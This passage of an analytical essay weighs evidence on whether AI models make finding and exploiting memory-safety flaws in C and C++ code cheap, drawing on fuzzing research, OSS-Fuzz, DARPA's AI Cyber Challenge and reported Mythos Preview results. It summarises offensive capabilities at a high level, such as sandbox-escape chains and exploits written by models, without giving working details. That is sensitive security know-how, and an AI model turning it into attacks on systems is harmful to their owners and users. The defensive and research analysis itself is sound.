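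Asking models to explain their answers exposes further mistakes. *Beyond True or False* (2026) reports that, across ten models, fewer than 30% of responses contained correct reasoning about both the vulnerable and the repaired version of the code.

More labelled examples of the usual kind don't seem to solve the problem. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports that models with extra training on such examples flagged repaired code simply because it resembled the vulnerable code. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's study, all seven models with extra security training scored between −3 and +4 in the last column of the table.

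The models may hold more information than their answers show. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one in 78% of pairs of similar length. The answers of the six models they compared directly ranked the vulnerable version higher in only 50% to 57% of all pairs. But the classifier's accuracy fell to about 55% when a fix had removed code instead of adding it, so it may mostly have been detecting added checks.

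### Judging one function in isolation

All these tests give the model a single function. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, studied functions from the most popular datasets and concluded that for more than 90% of them, nobody could tell whether the function was vulnerable without seeing more of the program. In one example, a function divides by a number it receives and crashes if that number is zero. This is a vulnerability only if another part of the program can pass it a zero. The researchers also came close to the leading detectors' scores with a simple model that only counted words.

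So a low score on isolated functions is weak evidence about what a model can do with a whole program. There is some direct support for this. Cichoń and Dmitruk report that the best published result for a single model without special training is about 22% of pairs correct. They also cite a system of cooperating agents that got 64% of the PrimeVul pairs right after first working out what the code was supposed to guarantee.

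### Learning from crashes

In the tests that Carlini and colleagues describe, Mythos Preview has the whole program and can check its guesses by running it and seeing whether it crashes. Each run produces a new labelled example, so nobody has to supply them.

Outside checks support this reply. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed. In October 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model anyone can download, examined a company's production code inside a published harness, and 94.5% of the flaws it reported were real. It is hard to see how models could do this if a lack of labelled examples were holding them back. These percentages only cover the flaws that the models reported, though, and nobody knows how many they missed.

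A weak detector may be enough to show a model where to look, which a crash oracle can't do. De Wachter and colleagues used their small model only to decide which functions to examine first, in a campaign that confirmed 187 memory-safety flaws. The lack of good examples may still matter for logic flaws, which a crash oracle can't confirm, but that does little to protect C code, whose memory-safety flaws it can confirm.

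Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and not to explicit training. Outsiders can't check this. Even without explicit training, a model trained on a large part of the world's public code and technical writing has training data that includes bug reports, security fixes and descriptions of old attacks. Ptacek, in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, counts this in the models' favour. If Anthropic's statement is true, models don't need the purpose-built collections of vulnerable functions that researchers had struggled to build, but they may still depend on what people have published about vulnerabilities.

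### Memorised flaws and variants

A model might also be recalling flaws that it read about in training. Carlini and colleagues now test mainly on zero-days for this reason. They argue that a zero-day cannot have been in the training data as a known flaw, because nobody knew of it.

This rules out memory of the exact flaw, if nobody has published it. But a model could remember a mistake fixed in one program and recognise the same mistake in another. Security researchers call this variant analysis, and De Wachter and colleagues note that Google's Big Sleep project described its own bug-finding that way. Variants are common partly because fixes are often incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully. To find variants, part of De Wachter and colleagues' system searches a project's history for fixes that added a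 missing check, then looks for similar code that still lacks one.

Whether a flaw is a variant of a known one makes little difference to the code's owner, because it is still an unpatched vulnerability. Decades of public fixes also give a model many patterns to try on programs that nobody has examined. The criticism matters more for predictions, because if models can find only variants, they and the attackers who rely on them should run out of flaws once somebody has tried every known pattern.

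Some of the published examples don't look like variants of known bugs. The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It combined a missing check that was normally harmless with a mistake in code that seemed impossible to reach. An attacker could exploit the two together, using a number large enough to wrap around past its limit, to crash the machine over a network. Each part is a textbook error, but the combination depends on details of OpenBSD, and it is hard to see which earlier fix the model could have copied.

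Anthropic chose that example, so it can't show how common such cases are. To find out, someone could take one random sample of the models' confirmed findings and another of flaws that people found, then compare the share in each that had an earlier public fix for the same mistake. If the shares were similar, the criticism would apply equally to human researchers.

### The Ladybird test

The Ladybird browser provided a natural test of how much models depend on earlier work. Its developers are writing it from scratch and allow no code from other browsers. Calif, whose *MAD Bugs* series pairs AI models with human security researchers, believed that nobody had ever published an exploit for Ladybird. Its team gave Claude the source code, and within a few hours Claude had found a use-after-free and written a working exploit.

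Calif published a correction on 24 April. Another researcher had found the same bug a few days earlier, reported it, and published a full account with an exploit. Ladybird's developers had already added a fix, but it was incomplete, and Claude had found the case it missed. The account was almost certainly too recent to be in Claude's training data, but the fix was probably in the code Claude was reading, and Calif doesn't report whether it influenced the search. The case is therefore no longer a valid test of discovery in unexplored code, but it is a fairly clear example of finding a variant of a known bug.

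The Ladybird case is better evidence about exploits. Claude had at most a few days' worth of published work on attacking Ladybird to draw on, yet methods that people had developed for other browsers worked almost immediately. Calif concludes that a model needs "prior art on the problem class, not on the target", because browsers that must run the same programs fast end up with similar internal designs. But Ladybird was an easy target. Calif itself says Safari's mitigations would have stopped the same attack at three separate points.

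### Techniques nobody has published

If Calif is right that models need published work on a kind of problem to solve it, they may fail where the best methods are secret. The researcher who raised this doubt with Ptacek still expected agents to produce working zero-days in practically everything, but only as variations on well-documented themes.

Ptacek replies that most exploit development isn't new science, and that the findings with the most impact tended to be the boring ones. He more or less concedes the objection for the hardest targets, such as phones and the major browsers, but denies that it matters elsewhere, which seems right.

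Even for browsers, a gap in the training data may offer less protection than it seems to. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities into an exploit that escaped two of a browser's sandboxes. The model could still have done this through persistent use of known methods. Outsiders can't easily tell, because they can't compare its work with unpublished techniques.

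A fair test would need someone who has unpublished techniques, perhaps a government agency or a company that sells exploits. They would pick a target on which every published method fails and their own succeeds, then let a model try to break into it on an isolated machine. If the model succeeded, that would seriously weaken this version of the objection too. Unfortunately, the people who could run the test have good reasons not to publish the result.

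### Programs without source code

A company that sells a program usually ships only machine code, the instructions that a compiler produces from the source. Machine code lacks the source's comments and most of the names that help a reader follow the code. Ptacek thinks keeping the source private now looks like the flimsiest defence. Even fairly inexperienced teams could already turn machine code back into something like source, and models are particularly good at translating between programming languages.

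In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) tested models on 20 Windows components containing 64 vulnerable functions, without access to the source code. SLYP, a system they built for this task, found all 64. General coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex missed up to 15 with their default settings. The best conventional analysis tool found at most 35 and raised many false alarms.

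The default agents could therefore find most of the flaws without source code, but they never produced a confirmed demonstration of one, while SLYP did so in 67.5% of cases. Lee and colleagues also used SLYP to find 39 zero-days in Windows services and drivers, which they reported to Microsoft. So far 23 of them have CVEs, and the reports have earned $203,000 in rewards, which is strong evidence that the flaws were real.

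Other researchers have had success with a similar approach. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes ClearAgent, a system that gives the model a plain-language view of the machine code alongside a version suited to analysis tools. ClearAgent then confirms each suspected flaw by constructing an input that triggers it when the program runs, which works with or without the source code.

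These results mostly answer the objection for Windows, but they may not apply to the neglected devices in Ptacek's argument. Microsoft publishes extensive documentation for programmers, and researchers have written about Windows flaws for decades, so a model has learned a lot about Windows without seeing its source code. The maker of an industrial controller may have published almost nothing, and the controller may use an unusual chip. Calif's reasoning suggests that models should still be able to find flaws in such devices, because a use-after-free is the same mistake on any device, but success on Windows doesn't establish that.

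Manufacturers could settle the question by testing a model on a few dozen such devices that contain flaws they know about but have never disclosed. They would count how many flaws the model finds from the machine code alone, then how many it finds when it also has the source code. If the two numbers were close, keeping source code private would provide almost no protection.

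## The objection that bug-finding was already automated

Some sceptics accept that language models can find memory-safety flaws but doubt that this changes much, because other programs have been finding them for decades. Fuzzing dates from 1990. *Raise or Check?* (2026) describes an early experiment in which Miller and colleagues fed random text to 88 programs and crashed more than 24% of them. By 2016 the machines in DARPA's first hacking contest could find, exploit and patch flaws without human help, though only in simplified programs, as *ATLANTIS* (2025) points out.

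Anyone could download a good fuzzer, including criminals. Browsers, operating systems and video libraries still stayed in C and C++, and their maintainers kept patching them. On this view, a language model is one more bug-finding tool. It will turn up a batch of flaws, maintainers will fix them, and the next batch will be harder to find.

As the sceptics say, automated tools had already made many flaws easy to find. But a great deal of C code had never been fuzzed, and people still had to do most of the work of building exploits.

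### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

The simplest fuzzer generates random inputs, and most programs reject nearly all of them immediately. Suppose a program opens a picture file only if the first four bytes spell a particular word. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random file has one chance in $256^4$, or about 4.3 billion, of passing the check.

A coverage-guided fuzzer does better because it keeps the inputs that reach new code and builds on them. It starts from a few sample files, and the developer compiles small markers into the program to show which branches of the code each input reaches.

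If the picture program compares the four bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to a new branch and the fuzzer keeps that file. It needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly a thousand altogether if every change falls on the right byte. If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, there is no partial success to keep, and the fuzzer is back to one chance in 4.3 billion. (Developers often get around this particular obstacle by giving the fuzzer a dictionary of likely words.)

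Symbolic execution works out the input instead of guessing it. *Fuzzing: Challenges and Reflections* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) describes how a symbolic execution tool analyses the paths through a program and enumerates them with a constraint solver. The tool would get all four bytes right at the first attempt, but a large program has far too many paths to enumerate.

### Nine years of OSS-Fuzz

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to fuzz important open-source software continuously and for free. By default, the service builds each project every day and runs fuzzers on the new build. It publishes each bug once the maintainers have fixed it, or after 90 days if they haven't.

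In its first five months, the OSS-Fuzz service tested 47 projects with 10 trillion inputs a day. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reports more than 1,000 bugs from that period, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities, including 17 in FFmpeg. By August 2025 the service covered 1,320 projects. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) reports a total of over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs since the launch.

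In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. That number had precedent, but OSS-Fuzz took nine years to reach its total, while Carlini and colleagues were describing about a month of work. Human reviewers had not yet checked most of their findings. Contractors had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

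### The rising price of the next flaw

The sceptics' best evidence that automated search has diminishing returns comes from Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*. They found that a fuzzer running on twice as many machines finds the same flaws in half the time, but that finding more flaws in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines for each additional flaw.

Their explanation starts from how rarely a random input triggers each flaw. If flaw $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being triggered by one input, then after $n$ inputs the expected number of flaws found is

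$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

Suppose a program has ten flaws. One input in 1,000 triggers the easiest, and each of the others is ten times rarer than the one before. The formula then gives:

| Inputs tried | Expected flaws found |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.7 |
| 10 million | 4.7 |
| 100 million | 5.7 |
| 1 billion | 6.7 |

Each additional flaw takes ten times as much searching to find as the last. But repeating a billion-input search on a thousand times as many machines takes a thousandth of the time.

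This favours a defender who searches first. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so it rents 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five more critical bugs. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find another five in a month, and might find fewer. Few criminals could afford that, which may partly explain why the feared collapse did not happen.

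The experiments covered almost 300 programs, two popular fuzzers and more than four years of processor time. Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by dividing the times from ordinary fuzzing runs, as if one machine had worked faster. This makes the results slightly optimistic, because real machines have to coordinate. Most of the data is about how much code the fuzzers reached, since only 25 of the programs came with a known vulnerability to look for. In libxml2, a library that reads structured text, progress suddenly sped up after a slow stretch, so a slowdown doesn't prove that a fuzzer has nothing left to find.

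Böhme and Falk's result corresponds to $b = 1$ in Lohn and Jackson's formula for the rate of discovery, $a t^{-b}$, whereas Lohn and Jackson assumed $b = 3$ for basic fuzzing. With $b = 1$, the total number of flaws found has no ceiling, but it grows only with the logarithm of the effort. Fuzzing therefore makes software much harder to attack with a fuzzer, but never removes all its flaws.

The law also applies only if everyone uses the same fuzzer. Each $p_i$ is the probability that the fuzzer's random changes trigger a particular flaw. A model that reads the code doesn't draw inputs from the same distribution, so a flaw that the fuzzer has a one-in-a-trillion chance of triggering might be easy for the model to find. An attacker who switches tools can therefore bypass the defender's head start.

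### A line of code that tools ran five million times

The FFmpeg flaw from 2010, for example, has a tiny $p_i$. FFmpeg's decoder numbers the pieces of each video frame, and it also uses one large number to mean "no piece here". A piece can be given that number only if its frame has tens of thousands of pieces, and frames in real video have a handful. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that automated testing tools had hit the flawed code five million times without catching the problem.

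Coverage feedback barely helps a fuzzer here, because a frame with 1,000 pieces runs the same code as a frame with 500. Fuzzers keep a rough count of how often an input repeats a branch, but AFL, one of the most popular, treats all counts of 128 or more as the same. Above that point, the count doesn't show whether an input is closer to triggering the bug. A reader of the code can find the bug without that feedback, by noticing that the counter can grow larger than the space reserved for it.

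The flaw is much weaker as evidence about danger, since an attacker would struggle to exploit it. A sceptic could fairly say that years of fuzzing had left only minor bugs in FFmpeg. But Mythos Preview also found several other vulnerabilities in FFmpeg's video code, and the developers had fixed three of them by version 8.1.

Other results show that FFmpeg isn't an isolated case:

- Google's Big Sleep found its SQLite flaw after existing fuzzing had missed it, and Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* counts more than 70 Big Sleep findings since, in projects including FFmpeg and curl, a widely used program for transferring data.
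- *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system of models and fuzzers that found 41 unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects that OSS-Fuzz already covered. Maintainers have confirmed 26.
- Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects. It produced 595 crashes in the two mildest of five categories and took full control of ten fully patched programs.

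All three comparisons, however, are biased against fuzzers. Years of fuzzing had already removed the flaws that fuzzers find easily, so those that remained were bound to be hard for them. A different kind of tool would look good on such code even if it were no better overall. Testing this would require having models find and fix a program's flaws first, then seeing what a fuzzer still finds in it.

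AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* generalises from the same pattern, arguing that fuzzing never found all the flaws in OpenSSL, the encryption library, and that each new tool exposes flaws the previous one couldn't reach. AISLE sells a tool of this kind, so it has a reason to expect that the flaws will never run out. If the paper is right, though, the sceptics' word "increment" isn't very reassuring, because the owner of the code has to deal with every increment, while an attacker needs only one that the owner has skipped.

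### Code that nobody fuzzed

A fuzzer can't test a library on its own. A programmer has to write a fuzz target, a small program that passes the fuzzer's data to the library, and keep it working as the library changes. Google has paid people between $1,000 and $20,000 to connect a project to OSS-Fuzz, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Shells Out $600,000 for OSS-Fuzz Project Integrations*. It presumably wouldn't have offered the money if volunteers had been doing the work anyway.

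OSS-Fuzz doesn't accept programs with private source code, although it invites their owners to run the underlying software themselves. The makers of Ptacek's printers and routers could have done so, and some probably did, but there is little sign that this was normal practice.

Böhme and Falk's law does not protect this code, because no defender has searched it yet and the easy flaws are all still there. Attackers could have fuzzed these programs at any time in the past twenty years and mostly did not bother. Sceptics might raise this as an objection, but it fits the argument they are trying to refute, that there were always too few people willing to do the tedious work.

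Models can now do some of that work. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* finds that researchers mainly use agents for the parts of fuzzing that need reasoning, such as writing fuzz targets and sample inputs, and use ordinary software to run the tests. *FuzzAgent* (2026) presents agents that build and run a whole fuzzing campaign. When its developers switched to a stronger model and changed nothing else, the campaigns reached 18% more code branches across 20 libraries. So even if fuzzing remains the better way to find most flaws, models could remove much of the labour that kept people from fuzzing neglected code.

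### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of models combined with older tools was the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven of the 42 entrants had qualified. Their systems had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of model credits, and the final lasted about 143 hours.

The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to it. A team earned points for an input that triggered a flaw, and up to three times as many for a patch. It could also earn points for judging whether a static-analysis warning was real, and for matching its own findings correctly. Wrong answers reduced the score.

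Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The share found in the semifinal a year earlier was 37%, although the tasks were different. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, of which DARPA counted 18 at the time, six of them in C. A later analysis, Zhang, Park and colleagues' *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), counts 25.

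DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the average for successful tasks of any kind, so it isn't the price of finding a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws, including patches. The cost per flaw is also hard to interpret, because several teams often paid to find the same one. Only $82,000 (23%) of the total was spent on models, and the rest was spent on computing, including fuzzing.

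All seven teams ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel. Six used models to produce starting inputs for the fuzzers, usually by having the model write a short script that generated the input. Five also had models look for flaws directly and try to trigger them. When an input came close but failed, these teams passed it to the fuzzers, hoping that random changes would trigger the flaw. One academic team, 42-b3yond-6ug, built its search around fuzzing and program analysis and gave models only supporting roles.

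To find out how much the older tools could do alone, Zhang and colleagues later ran plain fuzzers on the same programs, with 16 processor cores per fuzz target for up to six hours, three times over. The results differ sharply by language:

| Planted flaws | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Within reach of plain fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the teams' systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
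| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The C column is about the best evidence the sceptics have, because fuzzing could find three-quarters of the planted C flaws without a model. But the organisers had deliberately made many of those flaws easy to find. Three programs, which held 21 of the 40 C flaws, were included mainly to test patching and the sorting of duplicates.

The systems also found eight of the ten C flaws that fuzzing missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the advantage over fuzzing to models, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. Models did best when a task pointed to a recent change in the code, and when an input had to follow a complicated format or survive a step such as decompression. The two C flaws that no system found required several steps of encryption or scrambling, and the models made mistakes in those steps.

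Nobody has measured the models' contribution directly. Zhang and colleagues considered it too expensive to rebuild the seven systems on one platform and switch off one component at a time. The scores don't measure that contribution either, because several systems broke down during the final. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, and two leading teams stopped scoring around the time they received that program. A system that reliably applied ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

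The contest's choice of programs also favoured fuzzers. The organisers left five projects out of the scoring because they had no fuzz targets. Two of them, FreeRTOS and lwIP, are C code for small devices, the kind of software that worries Ptacek most.

### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

The models in the 2025 final were much weaker than those of the following spring. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence on whether Mythos Preview was such a large advance. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches different conclusions about finding flaws and exploiting them.

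Mythos Preview was a clear jump in exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, on which the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The sceptics' comparison with fuzzers is weakest on exploitation, because a fuzzer's output is a crash, and except in DARPA's simplified contest programs, a skilled person usually had to turn it into an attack. Models are lowering both $C_{find}$ and $C_{exploit}$ in the attacker's break-even condition, while fuzzers mainly lowered $C_{find}$.

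Epoch AI was unsure how much had changed in finding flaws. It found that 21 large organisations recorded 142% more high and critical vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in credits. With that much extra searching, an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

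Mythos Preview's best-known disappointment was curl, where it found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools, but those tools included several AI scanners. The result suggests that Mythos Preview added little to other models on a program that people had already searched thoroughly. It isn't evidence that fuzzing had been enough, since Big Sleep had also found flaws in curl.

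Epoch AI's doubt is therefore about whether Mythos Preview finds more vulnerabilities than earlier models did. The sceptics need a different claim, that models in general add little to fuzzers. Epoch AI's review concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, which counts against that claim. It also says that Mythos Preview produces fewer false positives and judges severity better, which reduces the time people spend on each report.

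### Fuzzers as a tool for models

Research that combines fuzzing with AI models that read code has made the choice between them look somewhat artificial. *OverrideFuzz* (2026), which presents a fuzzer for programs that run scripts, argues that the case for fuzzing was always economic. Experts were expensive and machine time was cheap, so it made sense to replace expert work with billions of automated runs. A model that reads code weakens that case. The paper predicts that fuzzers will keep a supporting role, trying large numbers of inputs where paying a model to invent each one would be wasteful.

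*FuzzingBrain V2*, which uses such a combination, found 36 of the 40 C flaws from DARPA's final, including 9 of the 12 that its developers class as hard. Plain fuzzing had found 30. However, the budgets were different, and the developers already knew what kind of flaws the contest contained.

A July study, *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026), gave a model-based tester and OSS-Fuzz three hours each. The tester reached more code in most of the libraries. OSS-Fuzz reached more in SQLite and in libpng, an image library, both of which have a lot of code for handling malformed input. The researchers give those two results little weight because such code rarely contains the functional bugs they were looking for. The results may matter more for security, since an attacker is likely to send a malformed file. The equal time limit also didn't mean equal spending, because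 running a model for three hours costs more than running a fuzzer for three hours.

### A fair comparison

To settle the argument, researchers would have to spend the same amount on fuzzing, on models, and on the two combined, then count the distinct validated vulnerabilities that each approach finds. The budget should cover all costs, including paying the programmer who writes the fuzz targets and the person who sorts real reports from false ones. Otherwise the comparison would leave out the cost of setting up the fuzzers and dealing with the models' mistakes. The models should be able to run the program and see it crash, but only those in the combined group should be able to start a fuzzer.

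The choice of programs matters just as much. Half could be C projects that OSS-Fuzz has tested for years, and half could be comparable projects that nobody has fuzzed. The first half would put fuzzers at a disadvantage because past fuzzing has already exposed bugs they can find. Each program should therefore also contain newly planted flaws of varying difficulty, which no model can have read about. The people judging whether a report describes a vulnerability should not know which method produced it.

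One budget wouldn't be enough, because the sceptics' claim is about what happens as the search continues. If $D(B)$ is the number of vulnerabilities a method finds for a budget $B$, the figure to watch is

$$D(10B) - D(B)$$

Böhme and Falk's law predicts that each tenfold increase in a fuzzer's budget will find about as many additional flaws as the last increase, or fewer. Running AI models with budgets of $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 per project would show whether they follow the same law. If they do, a defender who searches first can again make finding the remaining flaws too expensive for attackers, as Google could with fuzzers. If each increase instead finds more additional flaws than the last, a rich attacker could keep finding flaws that a poorer defender has missed.

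The never-fuzzed projects would be the most informative. If fuzzing found as many vulnerabilities there as models did for the same money, the sceptics would be right that discovery had been cheap all along, and the argument for a sudden change would have to be based on exploits. If models found several times as many, a long record of surviving fuzzers would be weak evidence that code will hold up against models.

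## The case for cleaning up C and C++ code instead of abandoning it

Owners of C and C++ code can search it for flaws with AI, just as attackers can. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, its maintainers could find them this way, fix them, and keep the program in C or C++. Mozilla and Anthropic both expect defenders to gain the advantage over attackers in roughly this way. That depends largely on how many flaws there are and how often attackers and defenders find the same ones.

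### What Mozilla and Anthropic expect

According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, browser makers had until recently quietly accepted that eliminating every exploitable flaw was unrealistic. They tried instead to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Mozilla now believes defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, calls the defects "finite" and says defenders can find them all.

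Mozilla bases its reasoning partly on having seen no bug from AI models that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on LWN's *Firefox* (2026). It doubts that future models will find flaws beyond human understanding, because engineers build Firefox in modules that people can reason about. If so, a model that matches the best researchers has no new kinds of flaws left to discover. But there may still be thousands more flaws like the ones already found, which people could have caught but missed for years.

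Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic are more guarded. They expect models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, mainly because developers will fix bugs before shipping new code. But they expect a turbulent period first, when attackers could gain the advantage if AI companies release models carelessly. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start.

That head start was short. Later the same year, TechSpot (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects. Schneier (2026) agrees in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that the technology favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

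### What removing 100 flaws achieves

Suppose a maintainer finds and fixes 100 flaws. If the program had 120, only 20 are left, and an attacker who searches at random will need about six times as long to find one. If it had 10,000, the attacker will need about 1% longer. In general, the attacker's search takes

$$\frac{N}{N - D}$$

times as long as before, where $N$ is the number of flaws at the start and $D$ is the number the defender removes.

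The same percentage reduction can leave very different numbers of flaws. Removing 95% of them, which is ISRG's guess for well-equipped projects, would leave 6 out of 120 but 500 out of 10,000.

Real searches aren't random, however, because some flaws are much easier to find than others. A defender only has to remove the flaws that attackers would otherwise find. Let $q$ be the chance that the defender has already fixed a flaw that the attacker finds. If the attacker finds ten flaws, and $q$ is the same and independent for each, the chance that the defender has already fixed all ten is $q^{10}$.

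| Chance of overlap ($q$) | Flaws still usable, out of ten | Chance that none is usable |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | practically zero |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 83% | 1.7 | 16% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Random searching would give an overlap of 1% if the program had 10,000 flaws and 83% if it had 120. Even at 83%, the attacker still has a flaw to use five times out of six. To reach 99%, the defender has to find nearly every flaw, or search in much the same way as the attacker and find the flaws first.

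### Whether flaws run out

Security researchers disagreed about how many flaws software contains long before AI models could find them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) describes two opposing views from 2014. Bruce Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful, or "dense". Dan Geer thought they were sparse enough for the US government to corner the market in them.

Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* looked for signs that the supply of flaws in software was shrinking. If searching uses up the flaws in one version of a program, reports of new flaws in that version should become rarer as it ages. Rescorla used a public US database to test this on Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which each had between 39 and 111 recorded vulnerabilities. None of the four showed a reliable decline.

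Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they first appeared in a release. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all 1,391 usable records produced a downward curve with a half-life of about three years. (Rescorla gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, and the fitted curve works out at 2.8.) But pooling exaggerates the decline, because a program released in 2000 could not yet have any five-year-old vulnerabilities.

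Rescorla then asked whether reporting a flaw does any good. A published fix also tells attackers about the flaw, and they can use it against everyone who hasn't installed the fix. In Rescorla's model, reporting reduces the total damage only if

$$p_r \,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

where:

- $p_r$ is the chance that an attacker would otherwise rediscover the flaw
- $C_{priv}$ is the damage from secret attacks before anyone publishes it
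- $C_{pub}$ is the damage from attacks after publication

If secret attacks would add a tenth to the damage, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only when the chance that someone else will find it exceeds 91%. Rescorla argued that this chance can't be higher than the share of a program's flaws that anyone ever finds. If flaws are dense, that share is tiny, and finding them one at a time achieves very little.

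Rescorla suggested putting some of the effort into faster patching instead, which would lower $C_{pub}$. Browsers have since started to update themselves, so the calculation looks much more favorable for Firefox today than it did for a typical program in 2004, though it has hardly improved for a router that nobody updates.

Ozment and Schechter reached a different conclusion in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They thought Rescorla's database was unreliable about when each flaw entered the code, so they worked out the dates by hand from OpenBSD's change history. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, 87 of which had been in the code since the start of that period. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

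Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only one fitted acceptably. In that model, the expected rate fell from one old flaw every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. By its estimate, people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42. The decline was slow, and half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment had earlier predicted a faster decline, using a smaller data set.

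A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, supports the trend. It covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox, and found that both became less vulnerable with age.

Neither Ozment and Schechter nor Rescorla could measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so fewer reports might mean fewer flaws or fewer searchers. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This is roughly what we would expect if the counts mostly reflected effort.

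An estimate of the flaws that remain also covers only those that people could find at the time. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found was in a feature added in 1998, the year the study began, and nobody reported it during the study. About a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD produced several dozen other findings. But Carlini and colleagues call the 1998 flaw the most critical, and it lets an attacker crash a machine, not take it over. That is a fairly good result for an operating system whose developers have spent decades removing flaws, and some of the better evidence that C code can become much safer with age.

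### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Rescorla's argument assumed that different people find flaws more or less at random. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that experience suggested other people were quite likely to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied, under the title *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, that the question was open and hadn't been studied enough.

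Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, later obtained unusually direct evidence from a group they call BUSBY, which gave them records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. For each exploit, they checked whether anyone outside the group had since discovered the underlying vulnerability and made it public.

The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and published 0.87% of the vulnerabilities in the stockpile in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year, and about 40% over the whole 14 years. Memory-corruption flaws lasted about as long as logic flaws.

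The yearly figure of 5.76% may be too low. It is the median of rates that varied widely from year to year, and an average life of 6.9 years implies a risk of about 13% a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also points out that the collection is small and may be unusual, and that the researchers could count only public discoveries. The data would therefore miss another government's secret discovery of the same flaw.

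Even at 13%, most of what defenders fixed in a given year would not have affected BUSBY's stockpile. Ablon and Bogart note that low overlap could mean that flaws are dense or that they are very hard to find. A defender with a new model that searches much better could remove most of the flaws if they are few and merely hard to find, but would find many, though not most, if they are dense.

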